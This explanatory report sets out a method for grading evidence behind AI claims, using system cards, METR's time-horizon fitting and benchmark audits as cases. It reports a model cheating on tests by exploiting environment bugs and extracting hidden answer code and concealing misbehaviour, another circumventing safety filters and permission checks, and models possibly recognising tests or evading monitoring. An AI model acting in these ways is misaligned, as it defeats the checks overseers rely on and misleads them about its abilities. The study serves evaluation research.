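# Grading the Evidence Behind Claims About AI Systems

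## What it means to grade the evidence for a claim about AI

Grading evidence means rating how well the available evidence supports a claim. Physicians who write treatment guidelines use a standard system called GRADE, and climate scientists and intelligence analysts have their own conventions. People who make or check claims about artificial intelligence (AI) have no general-purpose scheme in common use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. This definition covers both statements about what a model can do and assurances that it is safe to release.

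On 1 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. One sentence about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release, reports that Mythos 5.1 shows modest gains over earlier models but still has significant weaknesses, which in Anthropic's estimation "prevent the model from functionally substituting for scarce talent".

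A reader cannot tell how far to trust this sentence, because its parts have very different kinds of support. The part about the model's weaknesses is based on recorded ratings. Anthropic had specialists rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model helped in planning a catastrophic scenario. The biologists' median was 2, two chemists put the model level with a knowledgeable expert, a third chemist gave it 0, and nobody gave it the mark for a world-leading expert. Anthropic infers from those ratings that the model "cannot substitute for scarce talent", but one of its own exercises is evidence against this. Five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. The sentence also depends on the premise that a shortage of rare experts is what holds weapon-makers back, which no rating of a model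 can confirm. It is written in the present tense, but the reader needs to know whether some well-funded team will develop a new weapon with this model's help. Anthropic adds that it holds the judgement with some uncertainty, but does not say which of these parts is uncertain.

Anthropic calls this danger level CB-2. It is a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a developer's rules call for some action, such as stronger safeguards. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

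Published labels often leave out information from the tests behind them. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, gives an example from the system card for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI tested how well the model could persuade people and rated it low risk by voice, but in text it "marginally" crossed into medium risk. The scorecard read "Medium". Samadi worries that the label is more likely to be repeated than the qualification. Longer documents do not obviously help. Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length, read both and complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often found scores he had no way to interpret.

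### Four kinds of statement

One investigation can supply an example of each kind. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published the result in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

An observation is what somebody recorded in a test, a log or an incident, together with the conditions at the time. METR had the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, quotes its summary of them: since October 2025 the scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (Strictly, the scores are the observation, and the 1.9 is an estimate that METR fitted to them.)

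An inference is a conclusion that goes beyond the record. For example, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It inferred this share rather than measuring it, and warns that the number is very uncertain.

An assumption is something the conclusion needs but nobody has tested in the case at hand. Anyone who claims that growth has accelerated, for example, assumes that the earlier rate is a fair baseline. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concedes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

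A forecast is a statement about something that has not yet happened, or about a system that does not yet exist. METR, for example, saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next twelve months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion.

Safety engineers already separate some of these. In the scheme that Lee and colleagues describe, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects those facts, or assumptions, to a claim. Putting forecasts in a separate class is an adaptation of that scheme, and events in November 2026 show why it is useful. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of the company's research. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model did not have that effect. The estimated speedup was 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. A day after the release,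 Anthropic declared in the filing for its stock-market listing that the threshold had been met. The rule applies where the company will "observe or expect" the acceleration, and Anthropic had based its decision on what it expected from future models.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes both documents and argues that the observations alone should have been enough, since 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave a figure of 2 or more. An interval containing 2 supports neither a confident denial, as he rightly says, nor a confident assertion. It was true that Anthropic had met its threshold, but someone who heard only that would not know whether the doubling had happened or was still to come.

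### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true, and confidence is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement. People confuse the two most easily when the probability is low, because "very unlikely" sounds like a conclusion based on careful investigation.

Anthropic has made low-probability claims of both sorts about its models misbehaving. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that the model, when used inside the company, occasionally got around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That rate is low and fairly well supported. The monitoring caught several cases, so the company must have monitored at least tens of thousands of outputs, and anyone with access to the log could recount them. The figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

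Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an example of the other sort. It judges it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, meaning roughly that they pursue harmful aims across most situations while seeming well behaved. Nobody can count such cases, so the judgement rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of how they behave. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the behavioural evidence in particular. The probability may be as low as the company thinks, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

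When two people give the same probability but have different amounts of evidence for it, new evidence can move their estimates by very different amounts. For example, Anna and Ben each put the chance that a model fails on a given run at 1%. Anna has watched it fail 10 times in 1,000 runs. Ben is guessing, and he gives his guess about as much weight as ten runs, so it counts as 0.1 failures in 10 runs. Both then watch ten new runs, and the model fails once. Anna's estimate becomes 11 in 1,010, or about 1.1%, while Ben's becomes 1.1 in 20, or 5.5%. A decision based on Ben's original estimate was therefore far more exposed to new evidence than one based on Anna's.

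Published ratings often merge the probability of a harm with the quality of the evidence about it. In July 2026, with the release of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated alignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, as very low. In September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this source as low, and attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Uncertainty can justify raising an estimate that is close to zero, because the true probability could be much higher but only slightly lower. But readers cannot tell from the word "low" alone whether Anthropic had come to think the harm more probable or its own evidence worse.

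### Who makes the claims and who relies on them

Developers issue most claims about AI systems. Anthropic ran the majority of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, and it publishes system cards as well as periodic risk reports that cover all its models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. METR, an independent evaluator, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it model access and usage tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

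METR also comes closest to grading evidence in the sense meant here. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, assesses each major claim along three dimensions, including whether the information behind it is adequate. In May METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey in particular provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Anthropic's conclusion could still be true even if METR is right about the evidence for it.

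Scientific panels work from other people's results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second International AI Safety Report for policymakers, with guidance from more than 100 experts, but it does not recommend any policy. Regulators use developers' claims to check compliance. Anthropic maintains a separate framework for its duties under Californian and European Union rules, and the thresholds in its system cards come partly from that framework.

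Most other people learn of these claims through journalists. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The Indian Express listed the same figure under the heading "Employees seeing productivity boost". The sentence beneath it includes the word "self-reported", but the heading presents the employees' opinion as fact.

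### Why claims about AI are hard to grade

A grade for evidence about an AI system is close to useless without a date and a model version, because models change within months, often before anyone has finished studying them. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The version tested may also differ from the version released. Mowshowitz points out that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this early version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Lee and colleagues observe that a supplier may also update a model without the consent of the organisation that built a product on it.

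The developer holds most of the evidence. Anthropic gave METR wide access, then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help others go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it still leaves outsiders with less evidence.

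The public version of a report can also omit evidence that matters to its main claims. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of 2, but wrote in the private version that it had plausibly passed that point. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have reached the second conclusion on their own. Researchers have proposed AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit can give under such conditions.

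AI-enabled fraud and non-consensual intimate images already have documented victims, but the gravest harms from AI have not occurred, so there is no record of them to grade. Lee and colleagues write that people infer the severity of the worst cases rather than observe it. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" means that the tests did not settle the question, but readers will take it as a sign of danger or as a report that nothing was found, depending on how worried they are already. Policymakers cannot always wait for better evidence, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

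### The order of the work

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's threshold decisions come down to "vibes" after the company has gathered its data, but that most of them are good decisions. A grading procedure would not necessarily improve them, but it would help show what result would have changed the company's mind, which he also asks to know. Several of the tasks below are routine in other fields, but the sequence that combines them is an adaptation for AI and has no track record.

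1. Split the claim into observations, inferences, assumptions and forecasts, since each needs a different kind of support.
2. Judge each test result by itself, asking what the testers did and whether the test measures the ability in the claim.
3. Grade the whole set of studies that bear on the claim. Ten studies that share a flaw do not cancel it.
4. Combine the parts. A conclusion that needs every step to hold can be no firmer than the weakest of them.
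5. Adjust for secrecy where the developer keeps the tests confidential, and for ignorance where no adequate test exists.
6. Treat forecasts separately, because good evidence about today's model may say little about next year's.
7. Record the grade, with likelihood and confidence stated apart, the model version and the date, and the findings that would change it.

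## Splitting a claim into observation, inference, assumption and forecast

Splitting a claim, the first task in grading it, takes five steps:

1. Rewrite the claim as single statements. Break it at each "and", "so" and "because", and replace vague words with definite ones.
2. Label each statement an observation, an inference, an assumption or a forecast.
3. Name the record behind each observation, such as a log or a table of scores, and say who holds it. If there is no record, change the label.
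4. Write out the assumptions that the claim leaves unstated, by asking of each inference what else has to be true for it to follow.
5. Ask what finding would make each statement false. If nobody can think of one, the statement is probably too vague to grade and goes back to step 1.

Much of this is routine in educational and psychological testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies a standard sequence from that field to AI benchmarks: define the inference, specify the conditions under which it holds, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit. The requirement for a named record is an adaptation for AI claims.

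Suppose somebody had written in 2015 that computers had become eight times better at recognising images in five years and would soon match people. The observation is that the error rate reported in the competition on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition programs, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The inference is that computers got better at recognising images in general. It depends on the unstated assumption that ImageNet's photographs resemble the images people want recognised. The forecast is that computers would soon match people.

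Step 5 can be tested on fresh photographs. If the programs had improved only on ImageNet, they should do worse on new images. Another research team rebuilt the set by the original method and found that the programs did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but ranked in the same order. Results on other image sets were similar. So "eight times" has no support outside ImageNet, while "the newer programs are better than the older ones" has quite good support. Freiesleben and Zezulka narrow the claim in the same way, from absolute scores to rankings.

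### From a performance to a decision

Their sequence belongs to argument-based validity, an approach that the psychometrician Michael Kane developed for educational tests. On this view no test is valid or invalid in itself. A particular interpretation or use of its scores is valid to the degree that evidence supports every inference leading to it. There are usually four inferences:

- **Scoring** leads from a performance to a score. It assumes a suitable marking rule, correctly applied.
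- **Generalisation** leads from the score to the expected score on similar tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are enough for it: the model has not learned from the test items, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them.
- **Extrapolation** leads from the expected score to ability in the world, where the tasks and conditions differ from those of the test.
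- **Decision** leads from the ability to an action, such as hiring a candidate or releasing a model. Among other things, it assumes that the rule for deciding reflects the real costs and benefits.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge because the conclusion can fail if one inference fails, even if the others are sound.

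Scoring can also fail, although it looks like the safest step. ImageNet's rule counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a program that guessed miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan got full marks. A program that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign got none, although all five are sensible guesses for a dog sitting in a street.

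Anyone who follows Kane will therefore not label "the model scored 90%, so it can do the job" as one inference. Scoring, generalisation and extrapolation each get their own line and assumptions. The decision needs different treatment. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: the support for what a score means and the support for using it. He is right to separate them, at least for labelling. "We should release the model" is a recommendation, and no record could show it to be true. It is better to leave it unlabelled, label the factual statements it depends on, and state the value judgement openly (for instance, how much failure is tolerable).

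### What a score measures

A tester can use Kane's chain to check the step from a test to "reasoning", but gets little help from it in saying what reasoning is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, makes this complaint and prefers an older account. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.)

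In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to observable behaviour. They called these relations a nomological network. A tester checks whether scores for the ability rise and fall with scores for related abilities and are independent of scores for unrelated ones. In the theory of human abilities that Freiesleben borrows, people who reason well also tend to have good working memory, but are no more likely to have high emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that LLMs can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. In that case the benchmark is poor, or the theory does not fit LLMs, or both, and a tester cannot tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate benchmarks rigorously.

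The psychologist Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, under which a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for LLMs because researchers who study their internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, and nothing convincing for reasoning. But Borsboom's remark that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size" has some merit, and Freiesleben accepts that a coherent network does not establish a cause.

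On the network account, "the model reasons well" is a set of inferences about other scores, each of which a tester can check, plus the assumption that a theory of human abilities also applies to machines. Borsboom's account would add a statement about the model's internal workings, which most people would currently have to label an assumption. The network is compatible with Kane's chain, and Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical abilities typically need a network. His chain is probably enough for a claim about passing software tasks, but the network is worth the extra work when the claim contains a word like "reasoning" or "morality".

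Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is. Most evaluators average the marks, which amounts to classical test theory, where an observed score is the true score plus a random error that averages out to zero. Item response theory instead estimates ability from which questions the model got right, so success on hard questions counts for more. Other theories treat capability as a list of separate skills.

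The choice of theory can change the result. Jo and Wilson gave seven open-source models eight kinds of task and analysed the same answers under four theories. One model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier. Several models did badly at recommending films, which lowered their social reasoning estimates in an analysis that included no other skill to explain the failure. An analysis that included world knowledge as a separate skill attributed much of the failure to that, and so rated their social reasoning markedly higher. The demonstration was small, but it shows that "capability" here is an inference and the theory is an assumption, which the labeller should write down.

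Jo and Wilson also doubt that the errors of AI systems are random. A model's score shifts systematically with how the question is phrased, the sampling settings and the surrounding context, so averaging over many questions in one format will not remove the error. A development team can reasonably use benchmarks as rough tools for quick iteration without a theory behind them, as some engineers would argue, but that argument does not extend to public claims about what a model can do.

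### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a good case for the full procedure because the theory behind it is explicit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR (2026) explains the fitting in a March post on its modelling assumptions. The suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research. For some of them METR timed skilled people, and for the rest a researcher estimated how long a person would need. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds at a task of human length t:

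p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 8 hours and β = 1, the model would succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to a large family of similar tasks, and calculates its error bars by randomly resampling families, tasks and attempts thousands of times.

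In Jo and Wilson's terms, this method is close to item response theory, with human time used as the measure of difficulty. Its theory of capability is that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way. That theory can be wrong. In a January post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs. Price should track an engineer's hours fairly well, and the post's author, who was also a main author on the original paper, does not know why there was no correlation.

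The fitted curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the curve became steeper, which lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9.

### Three horizons from one set of runs

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 26 June. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

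METR normally marks a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts at nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end.

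An invented example shows how much the rule for scoring cheating can matter. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 57% if the tester discards them and 70% if they count as successes. With β fixed at 1, the corresponding horizons are about 11, 21 and 37 hours. A flatter curve would push them further apart.

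As a measure of what the model did within the rules, METR's standard treatment is correct by definition. The trouble starts when somebody reads the horizon as a measure of what the model is able to do, because each treatment then needs a different assumption:

- Marking cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly.
- Marking it as success assumes that it could have.
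- Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on comparable attempts where it did not cheat.

The published results do not test any of these. A model may cheat because it is stuck, or because cheating is quicker.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. They depend heavily on how well METR detects cheating and how it treats the cases it finds. The 270-hour figure is also far outside the range in which METR trusts its suite. In March the suite contained no task longer than 30 hours, so both 71 and 270 hours come from extending the curve past the last data point. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Only the 11.3-hour estimate falls within the range of the tasks, but that does not make its assumption about ability more likely to be true.

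### From the runs to "can work alone for a day"

A journalist who saw only the 11.3 hours might write that GPT-5.6 Sol "can work alone for a day". Step 1 exposes an ambiguity, since "a day" could mean eight hours of human work or 24 hours of the model running. The table uses the first reading, which is more favorable to the claim, and adds the forecast that a business reader would probably draw from it.

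| Statement | Label | Record or assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each run the model took certain actions and submitted a certain answer. | Observation | METR's run logs | The logs are incomplete or wrong. |
| In some of the runs it cheated. | Observation in blatant cases, inference in doubtful ones | The logs, read with METR's definition of cheating | A second reviewer using the same definition clears those runs. |
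| With cheating marked as failure, it passed a certain share of attempts at each task. | Observation, relative to that rule | The table of passes and failures | A recount gives different shares. |
| Its 50% horizon on tasks like these is about 11.3 hours. | Inference (generalisation) | Assumes that the human times are accurate, the curve fits and the tasks are a fair sample | Fresh tasks of the same kind give a very different figure. |
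| It would complete about half of the real software jobs that take a skilled person 11 hours. | Inference (extrapolation) | Assumes that real jobs are as self-contained and well defined as the test tasks | A trial on real projects finds a much lower rate. |
| It is reliable enough at a day's work. | Inference | Assumes a tolerable failure rate, which depends on the job | It fails eight-hour jobs more often than the job allows. |
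| It needs no help from a person. | Assumption | No record from these runs | Users regularly have to step in. |
| It will do a day's work alone for customers who buy it. | Forecast | Assumes all of the above, and that customers' jobs resemble those in the trial | Customers try it and it fails. |

The first four statements are about as reliable as METR's tests, so the fourth is already shaky, and the later ones have much weaker support. METR warned in a January post that real work often depends on context that the test tasks leave out, and that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If the same gap applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, its horizon would shrink from 11.3 hours to between 7 and 17 minutes.

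Reliability is a separate problem. With β = 1, a horizon of 11.3 hours implies a success rate of about 59% on eight-hour tasks. According to the January post, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

The time horizon does not support the word "alone". The same post says that a time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, not the length of time an AI can work independently. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. As of January, none of METR's tasks involved interacting with a person, so the tests could not show how much help the model would need.

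METR concluded, much more modestly, that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This is also an inference, based mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR used the other scores to check a suspect measurement against related ones, which is the kind of reasoning Cronbach and Meehl recommended. It assumed, without saying so, that a real jump in ability would have shown up in the scores OpenAI shared. The trend is weaker support, because extrapolating from it would miss a model that broke from it.

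The post contains another inference that is easy to mistake for an observation. METR and OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That inference assumes the worse tendencies would be about as visible. METR partly doubts this for later models, and says it could become more worried if they misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A count of incidents therefore cannot show whether the inference is right. A serious tendency that OpenAI's monitoring had missed would be evidence against the inference. But METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are evading the monitoring, because that takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

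### Whether any observation is free of theory

One might object that the first label, observation, never truly applies, because people's choices shape the results. Somebody decided what counts as a pass and what counts as cheating, and chose tasks that models could not do yet but might manage within a year or two. The human times also depend on choices. When several people finish a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, and the ordinary average would be about 25% longer. METR also leaves out people who tried and failed, which makes tasks look shorter.

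A statement that depends on a convention can still be labeled an observation, as long as the convention is stated openly. "The model passed 40 of 100 attempts, with cheating marked as failure" depends on a rule that someone chose, but it can keep the label if two people who accept the rule and read the same log would write down the same number. The GPT-5.6 Sol post supports this view fairly well. METR stated its rule and gave the results under two others, so a reader who dislikes the rule can see what difference it makes.

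But applying a rule takes judgement, and if careful reviewers disagree about which runs were cheating, the count is an inference. METR also believes the prompts and exact task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate describes the model's behaviour in that test.

The stated convention may also differ from the one in use. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty term that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Readers who had noted METR's conventions would still have had the wrong number. Finding such an error requires checking the calculation as well as its description, which takes the data and the code.

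Some conventions change the result too much to be left in a note, and redoing the calculation under the reasonable alternatives shows which ones. For recent models, METR found that fitting other plausible curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which generally stayed inside the published intervals, so a note is enough for the choice of curve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is 11.3 hours or over 270 hours depending on how cheating is treated. Anyone who cites either figure as the model's ability is assuming something about how it would have performed without cheating, and that assumption needs its own line.

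## Judging a single test result

METR's choice of how to count cheating moved GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from 11.3 hours to over 270. Scoring is only one of the places where a test can go wrong, and a grader can look for most of the others with eight checks:

| Check | What can go wrong | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version and safeguards | The testers ran an older version or left safeguards on. | Too low, as a measure of ability |
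| 2. Elicitation | The testers used poor prompts or tools, or too small a budget. | Too low |
| 3. Leaks | The model met the questions or answers in training. | Too high |
| 4. Scoring | The marking rejects right answers, or accepts wrong ones. | Too low if it rejects right answers, too high if it accepts wrong ones |
| 5. Number of runs | There were too few. | Could be off either way |
| 6. Human comparison | The people were unskilled or rushed, or the testers counted only those who succeeded. | Unskilled people flatter the model, and counting only successes does the reverse |
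| 7. Evaluation awareness | The model can tell a test from real use. | Usually too little misbehaviour, and too little ability if the model holds back |
| 8. Who ran and paid for it | An interested party chose what to publish. | Tilted towards that party's interest |

How much a flaw in a test matters depends on whether the claim is that a model can do something or that it cannot. If a model breaks into a test network despite poor prompts, the claim that it can do so stands. If it does not break in, the poor prompts are an obvious alternative explanation, so the result gives little support to the claim that it cannot.

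Five of the checks follow STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. This report adds the checks on leaks, evaluation awareness and money, as well as the column of effects.

### The model and the set-up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not finish a range named Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim based on the April result that "Mythos Preview" could not finish Cooling Tower would have been wrong within weeks, because the newer checkpoint had the same name.

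Safeguards cause a similar problem. A score of 5% on questions about weapons could mean that the model knows little or that it refused to answer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that testing only with safeguards on will make a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypasses them. If the claim is about what ordinary users will get, testing with safeguards off can make the model look more dangerous than it is.

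Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, can matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results on the same day in September 2026. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

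Those two figures come from different effort settings, but the difference in settings has little effect on the gap. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter still scored 96.7%.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard approach in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

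I think the right figure depends on the claim. The claim that Astra plays these games better than its rivals should rest on the 62.7%, because the rivals were tested with the same harness. The claim that Astra can solve nearly all of these games can rest on the 99.9%, because succeeding in one set-up is enough to show an ability. Comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% can't support a claim about progress, because the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one. That comparison still spread widely, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had published it too. With the same harness, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large.

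Testers sometimes limit a model's performance on purpose. In its suite of short cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare models across years. AISI says the cap understates what the models can do, but without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. The capped results are useful for tracking the trend but are poor evidence of the most a determined attacker could achieve.

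### Leaked answers and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs. The model writes a fix for each without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having experts filter bad problems out of an older benchmark, and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

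The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, not the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and since faulty tests can cause failures, these problems are probably more likely than the rest to have them. If the other 362 problems are sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty, or 16.4%. A model that could not pass any of those 82 would then score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

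The same audit also found leaks, which inflate scores. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the original human fix word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

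The two errors compound each other when the aim is to compare models, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that an equally able model fails. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks added, so the old scores can't be corrected. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then found faults that broke about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

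Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, audited its whole FrontierMath benchmark, so the error rate applies to the full set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Together these make up 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. The corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* on Backlist, a site that relays Epoch's posts. If so, the old scores were bad evidence of how much of this mathematics a model could do, though still fairly good for telling which model was better.

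A test can be marked accurately and still hide a difference between models. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that when the test's makers used their harder format, which requires the model to pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have reached the easier format's ceiling.

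### Three successes in ten

AISI's other range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and the newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10 in May, an apparent doubling.

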